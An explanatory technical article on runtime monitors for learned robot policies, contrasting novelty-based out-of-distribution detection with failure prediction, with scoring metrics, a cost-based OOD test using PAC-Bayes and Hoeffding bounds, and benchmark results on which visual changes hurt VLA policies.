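# Predicting the failure of learned robot policies versus flagging unfamiliar observations

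## What does a robot's runtime monitor watch for?

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller, computes a number from what the robot sees or plans to do, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Robots that learned their behavior from examples need one because they can fail in ways that no designer anticipated. Some monitors measure novelty, meaning how unlike the training data the current observation looks, while others predict whether the task will fail. Novelty and predicted failure often rise together, but a robot that relies on novelty to predict failure will sometimes stop unnecessarily and sometimes continue when it is about to fail.

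### How a learned policy acts

A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. In the example used here, a robot arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. This task, called Square, is part of the robomimic benchmark from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). One experienced operator guided a simulated arm through the task 200 times by remote control. The recordings contain images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the position of the gripper and its fingers, and the operator's commands.

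The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behavior cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning. The recordings become a list of pairs (s, a), where s is a state and a is the operator's action in it. Training looks for the parameters that make the policy's output in each state s as close as possible, on average, to the recorded action a. This objective does not include whether the nut ends up on the peg. After training, the policy runs by itself, and one attempt, from the start to success, failure or timeout, is called a rollout. In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses the Square task, a rollout has 500 time steps.

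Copying demonstrations has two well-known weaknesses. First, a small error takes the gripper slightly off the demonstrated path, where the next action is likely to be a little worse, so errors compound. Second, people do the same task in different ways. If the operator sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that outputs the average drives straight into it.

A generative policy avoids that average by sampling its actions from a learned distribution. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from random noise, which a network refines into actions over several rounds. In a task where the robot could push a block from either side, the policy learned both routes and kept to one within each rollout.

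Generative policies usually plan a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. The policy plans H actions, executes the first h, observes again and plans a new chunk. This keeps the movement consistent from one moment to the next. It also lets a monitor inspect the plan before the arm carries it out.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the square nut on the peg". According to *ActionCache* (2026), most VLAs join a vision-language model to an action head, which produces the movements. The dominant design for that head is now flow matching (*KerColle*, 2026), which works much like diffusion. If A is a demonstrated chunk of actions and ε is random noise, training mixes the two as (1−τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to output the direction A − ε, which leads from the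 noise to the demonstration. At run time, the head starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, takes four such steps to plan 16 actions, and the robot uses eight of them.

Larger models still fail. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that VLAs that score well on standard benchmarks do much worse when someone moves the camera or changes the arm's starting position. VLAs also fail under familiar conditions, when small errors add up.

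Many monitors use the observation embedding, the vector into which the policy's encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's state. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-matching policy on the Square task with an embedding of 274 numbers and an action chunk of 160. The policy succeeded in about 90 percent of 1,000 rollouts, compared with 62 percent for Mandlekar and colleagues' plain behavior cloning from camera images. The failures had little in common, with the nut slipping out of the gripper early or late, landing tilted on the peg, or never leaving the table.

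### Two kinds of trigger

A novelty score measures how much an observation differs from the training data, without using any information about whether the task succeeds. A simple version is the distance between the current observation's embedding and the nearest embedding from the demonstrations.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure predictor as a function that takes all observations and action chunks up to the present. It should output 1 if the policy, left to run until the time limit, would not complete the task, and 0 otherwise.

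A monitor can use the same score to predict failure and to flag unfamiliar observations. Xu and colleagues had only successful demonstrations to learn from, so they treated failed rollouts as out-of-distribution and used unfamiliarity as the failure signal. *MAIA* (2026) describes this as a common approach, alongside newer methods that assess the consequences of planned actions. The two triggers still differ in meaning, because a policy can succeed even when an observation is unfamiliar. Both need a threshold, which researchers often set by conformal prediction, a method that uses past successful runs to bound the false-alarm rate.

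An alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it. According to *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), the robot can stop, plan again, switch to a fallback or ask a person for help. With the nut in the gripper, that might mean freezing above the peg, sampling a new chunk, setting the nut back down or calling an operator. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a different fallback, switching mid-task to a stronger policy that is too resource-intensive to run all the time. All of these responses take time, computation or human attention, so a false alarm wastes resources even when nothing breaks.

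### Where novelty and failure come apart

Crossing the two questions, whether the observation is familiar and whether the rollout succeeds, gives four cases.

| | The rollout succeeds | The rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar observation | The usual scene, and the nut goes on the peg. The novelty trigger stays silent: right. | The usual scene, but the grip is slightly off and the nut slips. The novelty trigger stays silent: wrong, a missed failure. |
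| Unfamiliar observation | A new cloth covers the table, and the nut goes on anyway. The novelty trigger fires: wrong, a false alarm. | Someone has knocked the camera, and the gripper closes beside the nut. The novelty trigger fires: right. |

A novelty trigger's measured performance therefore depends on how many test rollouts fall into each cell. If every unfamiliar rollout in a test fails and every familiar one succeeds, the trigger will appear to detect failures perfectly.

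*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, shows how much a novelty score's usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar states coincide with failure. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a score based on unfamiliar embeddings performed strongly because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. On a box-closing task with changed box sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of rollouts, but a novelty score computed from the policy's own embedding flagged every rollout, including the successful ones.

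In another example, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm mid-rollout to imitate a bump. On a task of moving a soda can, the success rate fell from 98 to 84 percent. A detector that flagged every bump would have caught all the failures among the bumped rollouts, but it would also have raised false alarms in the 84 percent that succeeded.

A novelty trigger makes the opposite error when the nut policy fails under the usual camera, because nothing looks unusual at the start of those rollouts. Once the nut has slipped and lies where no demonstration left it, the observation may become unfamiliar and the trigger may fire, but too late to prevent the slip.

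Römer and colleagues use the four cases as a test for any score. The score should be lowest for familiar successes, higher for unfamiliar successes, higher still for familiar failures, and highest for unfamiliar failures. The middle step is the hard one, because a score that measured only how unfamiliar the scene is would rank a successful rollout in an unfamiliar scene above a failing rollout in a familiar one.

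### How researchers score a monitor

By convention, a failed rollout counts as a positive because the monitor is meant to detect failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is their average, (TPR + TNR)/2, so a monitor that flags every rollout and one that flags none both score 0.5, however rare failures are.

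Unlike these figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the alarm threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detectors with similar AUROCs can still differ in ways that matter in use. Ahmed and colleagues compared two detectors on the same VLA. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988, but the better one raised half as many false alarms.

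Alarm timing is measured separately, by detection time and lead time. Detection time is how far into the rollout the first alarm comes, usually as a fraction of the maximum length. Römer and colleagues average it over the failures the monitor caught. Liu and colleagues also include missed failures, each with a value of 1, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure, positive if the alarm comes first.

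A made-up batch of 20 nut rollouts shows why accuracy is not enough. Fifteen succeed, all before step 300. In the other five the nut slips at step 200, and the arm gropes about until the time limit at step 500. Four monitors watch the batch:

- The silent monitor never fires.
- The final check fires at step 500 if the nut is not on the peg.
- The clock fires at step 300 if the rollout is still running.
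- The forecaster fires at step 150 in four of the five failures, and also in three of the 15 successes.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.75 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | none |
| Final check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −300 |
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −100 |
| Forecaster | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.68 | +50 |

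The final check has perfect plain and balanced accuracy, but it only reports an outcome that is already visible. The forecaster scores 0.80, and it is the only one of the four monitors that leaves time to save the nut.

Detection time alone is a poor measure of a monitor, because one that fires at the first step of every rollout gets the best possible score but is useless. Römer and colleagues recorded something close to this on a chair-pushing task, where one novelty-based method had a detection time of 0.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

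Their remedy is timestep-wise accuracy, the fifth column of the table. It is balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure earns 1 minus its detection time instead of a full point. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports the measure, which has become popular, together with accuracy and detection time. The forecaster earns 0.7 for each of the four failures it catches out of five, an average of 0.56 over all five. Averaging that with its 0.80 on successful rollouts gives 0.68. The final check drops back to 0.50. But the clock still scores higher than the forecaster, because the measure counts detection time from the start of the rollout and ignores when the nut slipped.

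A real monitor's score can largely reflect elapsed time. Römer and colleagues found that methods that add up a score over the whole rollout recognize failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. In the simulated tasks of Xu and colleagues, one such method raised its alarms only after the average successful rollout had ended. Computing AUROC early in the rollout is a partial safeguard. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores from the first quarter of each rollout. On long simulated tabletop tasks absent from its training data, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.71 with one VLA, well above chance but far below the 0.99 that a detector can reach with the whole rollout.

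### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A failure detector reports a failure that is under way, while a failure predictor warns of one before it happens. In the nut task, Xu and colleagues found that their score jumped when the gripper lost its hold on the nut. This is detection, since a predictor would have raised an alarm while the nut was still in the gripper. Detection can still be valuable because the arm may be able to pick the nut up again. Agia states that the dissertation's monitor detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. Liu and colleagues do both, with one risk score for the current image and another for the state that they expect the next actions to produce.

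Whether an alarm predicts a failure or detects one depends on when the failure begins, and researchers define that moment differently. Ahmed and colleagues place it at the last drop of the object, or at the step by which a set share of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes earlier. Huang and colleagues compare their alarms with the moment when the failure becomes visible. Römer and colleagues use a stricter definition, because a rollout may be bound to fail well before anything looks wrong, for instance when the gripper closes on the nut at an angle that will never fit the peg. An alarm between that grasp and the botched placement counts as a prediction if failure begins when it becomes visible, but under the stricter definition the rollout has already failed.

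A warning must leave enough time to act on it. A warning 50 steps ahead may be early enough to sample a new action chunk but far too late for a person to take over the controls. *PREFAIL* (2026), which deals with fast lift-and-place movements, notes that existing benchmarks do not capture when it becomes too late to act, so their scores do not show whether an alarm would have come in time to help.

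## What should count as out-of-distribution for a robot?

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data, but they disagree about what "unlike" should mean. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition of OOD and noted that papers often leave the term undefined. It also noted that researchers tend to blame OOD data whenever a model fails on new inputs. Used that way, the term cannot explain the failure, because any input that causes a failure is OOD by definition.

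Whether a monitor's alarm counts as false depends on the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). In the nut task, the rollout succeeds despite the new tablecloth, so an alarm is correct if the tablecloth makes the scene OOD but false if only changes that hurt the task count as OOD.

### A changed data source or an unreliable model

Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that the term "out-of-distribution" usually mixes. One is distributional shift, which occurs when P_train, the distribution that produced the training pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y, differs from P_test, the distribution that produces the data in use. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a delivery drone trained on daytime images flies at night. Sometimes the mix of correct outputs changes, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. The relation between x and y can also change,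 as when a drone's actuators wear out and a learned model of its motion becomes wrong.

The other idea is functional uncertainty, which is about whether a particular model's output on a given input can be trusted. A model can be unreliable on a rare input even if P_test equals P_train, because a finite training set may contain few similar examples. It can also remain reliable under a large shift. Functional uncertainty can apply to a single image, whereas a shift is a property of a whole population of data.

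Common detection methods measure neither idea directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped. A standard measure of distance from the training features separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The same could happen to a monitor that uses a policy's observation embedding, since an encoder trained to copy actions may discard a difference that matters later. Li and colleagues want detectors to identify a changed distribution more faithfully, but even a perfect detector of this kind would flag the harmless tablecloth.

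Sinha and colleagues argue for judging a robot's whole system in closed loop, meaning with each action affecting what the robot observes next. If a drone's vision model fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, a collision is unlikely, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. A test of the vision model alone would count both misses equally. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make it impossible to avoid.

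A closed loop also complicates the comparison with training data. Engineers usually train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a single trip may have only one kind of weather. The vehicle's inputs then differ statistically from the training set even when nothing is wrong.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes of a shift from its effects. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues found that definitions were still inconsistent in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards. They define a shift as a change in the process behind at least one of five parts of an interaction step: the starting state, how the state produces observations, how the policy produces actions, how the environment responds, and the reward. A drop in performance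 is only a possible effect of a shift.

This makes claims about robustness more precise, since a policy that tolerates new lighting may not tolerate new friction. It is less useful for deciding when to stop a robot, because a shift in this sense may be harmless. Wibowo and colleagues also leave open how to tell from a robot's data which part has changed.

### A definition based on cost

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) instead defines OOD by its effect on the task. The robot's environment E is everything outside the robot, including objects, obstacles and wind. A policy π that attempts the task in E incurs a cost C_E(π) between 0 and 1. In the nut task, the cost could be 0 if the nut ends up on the peg and 1 if it does not, so the expected cost would equal the failure rate.

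Let D be the distribution of training environments and D′ the distribution of new ones. The new environments are OOD only if

C_D′(π) > C_D(π),

that is, if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. Otherwise they are within-distribution. A tablecloth that leaves the failure rate unchanged is within-distribution for this policy, though it may be OOD for another policy that the cloth confuses.

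Changes that make a task easier never count as OOD under this definition. For example, in *MotionForge* (2026), a benchmark in which robots handle moving objects, most policies kept or improved their success rates when the objects moved more slowly than in training, and generally did worse when the objects moved faster.

Nobody can observe either expected cost directly, since both are averages over unlimited numbers of environments. For the training side, Farid and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They choose a prior distribution P₀ over possible policies before looking at the training data. Training on m environments, the set S, turns the prior into a posterior distribution P, from which they draw the one policy that the robot will run. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy satisfies

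C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

Here C_S(π) is the average cost on the training environments, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution of policies from the prior. The true expected cost is at most the training cost plus a safety margin. The margin grows when training has fitted the policies closely to the data and shrinks as the number of environments rises. With δ = 0.01, the margin is at least 0.14 for 500 environments and at least 0.03 for 10,000.

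This version of the PAC-Bayes bound applies to a single policy, which suits a robot that attempts each new environment once. Older versions apply to the average over many random policies. The same reasoning that gives the upper bound, U, also gives a lower bound, L = C_S(π) − √R.

The robot then attempts the task in n new environments and records its average cost, C_S′. Let τ be the amount by which C_S′ exceeds U, or 0 if it does not. The test starts from the assumption that the new environments are no worse than the training ones. The p-value is the probability of seeing an average cost at least this high if that assumption is true. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value by chance, gives

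p ≤ exp(−2nτ²).

This holds whenever the training bound holds. If the right-hand side is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the verdict is "out-of-distribution". A mirror-image test measures how far C_S′ falls below L, and if the result is small enough, the verdict is "within". If neither test is conclusive, the verdict is "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that the two tests cannot both succeed on the same data. Their second detector puts a confidence interval on the difference in cost and lets the user cap both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate in advance.

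### Mugs and bowls

In one experiment, a robot arm with an overhead depth camera learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs. An attempt cost 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. Farid and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.1 on the expected cost, with δ = 0.01. (The formula above cannot give a value that low for 500 environments, so they presumably computed it with a tighter version of the bound.)

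Now suppose the arm meets a new type of object and fails three times in a row. The average cost is 1, so τ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or about 0.008. The verdict is "out-of-distribution". Other made-up outcomes with the same training bound and a level of 0.05 show how the evidence builds up:

| Attempts | Failures | τ | Bound on the p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
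| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.198 | Unknown |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.039 | Out-of-distribution |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.146 | Unknown |
| 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.034 | Out-of-distribution |
| 10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.449 | Unknown |
| 40 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.041 | Out-of-distribution |

When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their detectors flagged the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. Neither detector fired on mugs from the training distribution. The real arm also tried to grasp mugs from a progressively wider area of the table. The detectors fired once the range of positions reached 0.5 m, so a familiar object counted as OOD when its position made the grasp fail often enough.

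The "within" verdict is much harder to reach with a good policy. The lower bound L cannot exceed the upper bound of 0.1, so the result of ten perfect grasps can be at most 0.1 below L. The mirror-image test then gives at best exp(−2 × 10 × 0.1²), or 0.82, and the verdict is "unknown". The arm would need at least 150 successes in a row before the test could confirm that the new objects were no worse than the training mugs.

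### The drone comparison

Farid and colleagues also trained a drone to avoid cylindrical obstacles. Its policy received a depth image and assigned a probability to each of several prerecorded maneuvers. The cost was 0 if the drone stayed at least a set distance from every obstacle, and rose toward 1 as it came closer.

They compared their detectors with two established baselines. The maximum softmax probability method treats an environment as unfamiliar when the policy's highest output probability is low. MaxLogit applies much the same test to the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities. In simulated environments with four randomly placed obstacles, the policy's expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. The softmax baseline flagged 100 percent of these test sets and MaxLogit flagged 98.6 percent, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1 percent.

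Whether those baseline alarms were false depends on the definition. Wibowo and colleagues would count the changed obstacle layout as a shift, so by their standard the baselines were right. But in new environments from the training distribution, the baselines also raised alarms more often than the 5 percent limit allowed, which is a fault under either definition. The cost-based detectors stayed within that limit, but when the cost rose only slightly, they missed more of the harmful shifts than the baselines did.

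The advantage of measuring costs was clearest in wind. In flights with a real drone, a fan produced wind of up to about 5 m/s, and both cost-based detectors fired at the highest setting. The depth image cannot show wind, so a monitor that relies only on the policy's output for that image cannot detect it. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) explains more generally that a change in controller settings, delay or external force does not alter the first observation, because the robot has not yet moved. The policy therefore commits to its first action chunk without any sign of the change.

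### The price of waiting for costs

The test detects a harmful change only from completed attempts, so it cannot warn of the first failure. If the failure rate rises modestly, it may need dozens of attempts, as the last row of the table shows. That may be acceptable when a failure means a dropped mug, but not when it means the drone hits someone. The result also doesn't apply to individual attempts. Bowls may be OOD as a group even though the arm will manage the next one.

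The p-value is also valid only if the batch size is fixed in advance. A robot that runs the test after every attempt has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a test that stays valid however often it runs. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss by more than a chosen tolerance.

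Their method also needs fewer observed outcomes. A second model estimates the missing ones, and a small set of true outcomes corrects its bias. Suppose a video model labels 15 percent of 200 unchecked grasps as failures. A person then checks 20 other grasps and finds three failures where the model labeled two. The model's estimate was 5 percentage points too low on the checked grasps, so the corrected failure rate is 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on robots.

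*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) goes further by replacing all the true errors with estimates. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without any true outcomes need assumptions that are hard to check. With or without true outcomes, the alarm still concerns average performance over time.

Farid and colleagues suggested predicting how badly a policy will perform instead of waiting to observe it, and in 2022 members of the group published a failure predictor for vision-based robots. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict a policy's failure rate under a new condition without testing the robot there. An image-editing model changes ordinary camera images, for instance by adding a person near the table. A novelty detector then measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary ones in the policy's embedding. They set the detector's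 threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the policy's usual failure rate. The share of edited images it flags is the predicted failure rate under the new condition.

In more than 500 robot trials covering 12 changed conditions, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65 percent to 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter more, because in these conditions larger distances in the embedding corresponded to larger drops in success.

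### A definition for a single moment

To apply the cost-based definition during a rollout, a monitor would have to estimate the expected final cost given everything the robot has observed so far, assuming the policy keeps control. It could then compare this estimate with the normal cost, but it would need a tolerance because some moments in ordinary rollouts are riskier than average. If the usual failure rate is 10 percent, the monitor should not stop the robot for a slightly awkward grasp that raises the risk to 12 percent.

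This version of the definition also no longer defines OOD by difference from the training data. If the gripper holds the nut at a bad angle in an otherwise familiar scene, the expected cost is high and the moment counts as OOD, so an OOD detector under this definition is a failure predictor.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a monitor on nearly this definition. They call an image anomalous if the system would fail when started from the state the image shows. Their example is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. For each position and heading in a grid, they rendered the camera image, computed the steering command and worked out whether the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds. They then trained a classifier on 240,000 images labeled this way.

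The classifier was right for about 90 to 98 percent of images from new airports and a new time of day. Gupta and colleagues also tried labeling images by the vision network's error, but this label often disagreed with the outcome because some large errors did no harm and some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway. Most of the classifier's mistakes came near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where almost identical images led to opposite outcomes. It also did poorly with yellow runway lines, which were absent from its training images.

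The method depends on a simulator and on a state that three numbers can describe. Few manipulation tasks are that simple, so recent monitors use substitutes for the expected cost. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) retrains a navigation policy to compress each image while keeping the information that predicts the correct action. Its OOD score measures how unusual the compressed version is. The compression should remove details that don't affect steering, but the score still doesn't measure whether the policy will succeed, because an unusual scene can call for an unusual action that the policy performs correctly.

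Another substitute is task progress. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear function to estimate the fraction of a task remaining from a VLA's internal activations. Their monitor, which needs no examples of failure, raises an alarm when this estimate exceeds the fraction that should remain at that time by more than a set threshold. For example, if a task usually takes 200 steps, 0.4 of it should remain at step 120, so an estimate of 0.7 would put the robot 0.3 behind schedule.

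Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation by adding noise, blur, color changes or obstructions to the camera images partway through a rollout. On tasks outside the policy's training, scoring the robot each time it planned new actions gave an AUROC of 0.833. A detector trained on labeled OOD examples reached 0.935, but the progress monitor did slightly better on kinds of disturbance that detector had not seen, with 0.871 against 0.844. These scores mainly measure how well the monitor recognizes altered images, some of which may have been harmless. Because progress here means time remaining in a successful run, a slow but sound rollout can also look stalled.

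*HIL-UMI* (2026) defines OOD by comparing the policy with a human demonstrator. A situation is OOD if the policy's likely actions differ greatly from the demonstrator's, or if the system predicts little benefit from actions that moved the task forward. This definition helps in choosing new training data, but a robot working alone has no demonstration to compare with.

Römer and colleagues look for observations that differ from training in ways likely to hurt the policy, though the part of their method that examines observations is still a novelty detector. The forward-looking risk score from Liu and colleagues comes closest to predicting that harm, but it needs recordings of both failed and successful rollouts.

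## Which visual changes set off a novelty alarm without harming the task?

The usual causes are new lighting, a different background and extra objects near the workspace. Many robot policies still succeed under these changes, but novelty detectors raise about as many false alarms under them as when the camera moves, a change that often makes the same policies fail. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the policy and the strength of the change.

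### Why a harmless change looks large

A camera image contains many numbers, but the correct action depends on only a few facts, such as where the gripper, the nut and the peg are. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, receives images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and dimming the lamp lowers each by 0.1. The distance between the old image and the new one is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If the light stays the same but the nut lies somewhere else, and this changes 800 pixels, or 2,400 numbers, by 0.5 each, the distance is 0.5 × √2,400, or about 24. A novelty score based on pixel distance would therefore be higher for the dimmer lamp, even though the robot needs a new grasp only when the nut has moved.

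For this reason, Römer and colleagues measure novelty in the policy's own observation embedding. The policy chooses its actions based on that embedding, so a detail the encoder discards can affect neither the actions nor the novelty score. They argue that anomalies in the embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations.

This helps only as far as the encoder discards irrelevant detail, and common encoders keep much of it. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) found that DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, made an agent much less sensitive to lighting and object appearance, but every agent in the study still depended somewhat on how surfaces looked. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) tested what encoders retain by training models to estimate lighting and background changes from encoded image features. The estimates were more accurate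 with DINOv2 and SigLIP, the two encoders in OpenVLA, than with V-JEPA 2, which learns from video.

The information is also present deeper inside the policy. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a linear classifier using only the representation that OpenVLA forms of the first image and the instruction, before the robot moves. On tasks not seen in training, the classifier identified which of seven kinds of change they had made in 91 percent of cases. It recognized 94.5 percent of the background changes and 83.5 percent of the lighting changes.

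A policy can keep such details and still act correctly. Suppose a change of light shifts the embedding by a vector δ. A distance-based novelty score grows with the length of δ. The planned action changes by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J holds the action's sensitivity to each number in the embedding. If δ points in a direction that does not affect the action, Jδ is close to zero however long δ is, so the novelty score rises while the robot moves almost as before.

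Training can push the effect of an irrelevant visual change out of the main directions along which a policy's representation moves during a task, without removing that effect. *Copper-Policy* (2026) measured how much of the shift caused by a visual disturbance lay in the top eight of these directions. The share was 81 percent without an added training objective and 14 percent with it. The lower share should make the policy more robust, but a novelty score that weighs all directions equally would still count the other 86 percent of the shift.

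An encoder also cannot safely discard all information about light and texture. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that a shadow or a surface texture may be irrelevant at one moment and show how an object is tilted at the next. The nut policy might ignore shadows while the arm crosses the table, then need them to estimate the nut's height above the peg.

### Which changes hurt the task

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered one feature at a time in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, to find out which changes matter. They swapped the textures of walls and tables, and varied the color, direction and shadows of the light. They changed the object layout by adding distractors or moving the target object. They also moved the outside camera, started the arm at different joint angles, added noise or blur to the images and reworded the instructions.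 The table shows success rates in percent for OpenVLA; an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, with and without its wrist camera; and π0, a VLA that uses flow matching.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Instruction wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
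| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |

A new background lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by less than 5 points, while a new starting position lowers it by 60. The original OpenVLA does badly under every change. One reason may be that it has only an outside camera. A wrist camera records the object from close up, and its image changes less with the room's lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of rollouts.

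The figures for object layout combine the effects of adding distractors and moving the target object. For five of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested, distractors lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Distractors did more harm in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark with seven VLAs. Adding an object was among the least harmful changes there, but the policies still kept only 78 percent of their normal success rate on average.

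Newer policies handle visual changes better, but not all of them. *ΔWAM* (2026), a model that predicts future images along with actions, succeeded in 94.1 percent of LIBERO-Plus tasks with a new background and 86.8 percent with new lighting. It reached 96.2 percent with new starting positions, but only 60.9 percent with a moved camera and 58.4 percent with a new layout. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lighting changes reduced the performance of π0.5, the successor to π0, by just 0.8 points.

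Across the six recent policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), camera and robot changes were the most harmful, with average success rates of 58 and 60 percent. The benchmark's explanation is that after the camera moves, the same point in the image corresponds to a different place on the table, so the policy has to translate what it sees into different movements. A new lamp changes the lighting but not which place on the table each image point corresponds to.

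In other tests, too, changes in appearance generally did little harm. In the simulated tasks of *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts when the color, shadows and intensity of the light changed, and new background and table textures lowered success by less than 5 percentage points. *HABIT* (2026) tested a real robot with a nature scene hung around its workspace. Success stayed at 65 percent on a waste-sorting task and fell from 70 to 65 percent on a food-storage task, although the tabletop itself remained the same.

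The strength of a change matters as much as its kind. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran the same 80 simulated household episodes with and without each change. The policy succeeded in 59 episodes under normal conditions and in 57 under the strongest change of lighting. With mild blur it succeeded in 44, with medium blur in 18 and with strong blur in none. An alarm that fired at every strongly blurred image would have been right all 80 times, while one that fired at every lighting change would have interrupted 57 successful episodes. (The lighting result hides some movement in both directions, since ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes.)

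A new tablecloth can make a policy fail, even though it was harmless in the nut example. *Mask World Model* (2026) trained policies for a real robot on 50 demonstrations per task, all under one visual condition, then changed the tablecloth, the lighting or the color of the objects. Changing the tablecloth reduced success the most, to 3.8 percent of attempts for one policy and 27.5 percent for the paper's own, more robust policy. A monitor therefore can't safely rely on a fixed list of harmless changes, because a policy with little variety in its training data may fail under any of them.

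### Changing only the camera image

Most of these benchmarks alter the scene, the camera or the robot. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered only the image that reached the policy, so the objects, the robot and the test for success stayed the same. In each condition, they ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five long LIBERO tasks, for a total of 100 episodes. One alteration covered part of the image with a black rectangle, another shifted the whole image to imitate a jittering camera, and a third rescaled the image's red, green and blue values.

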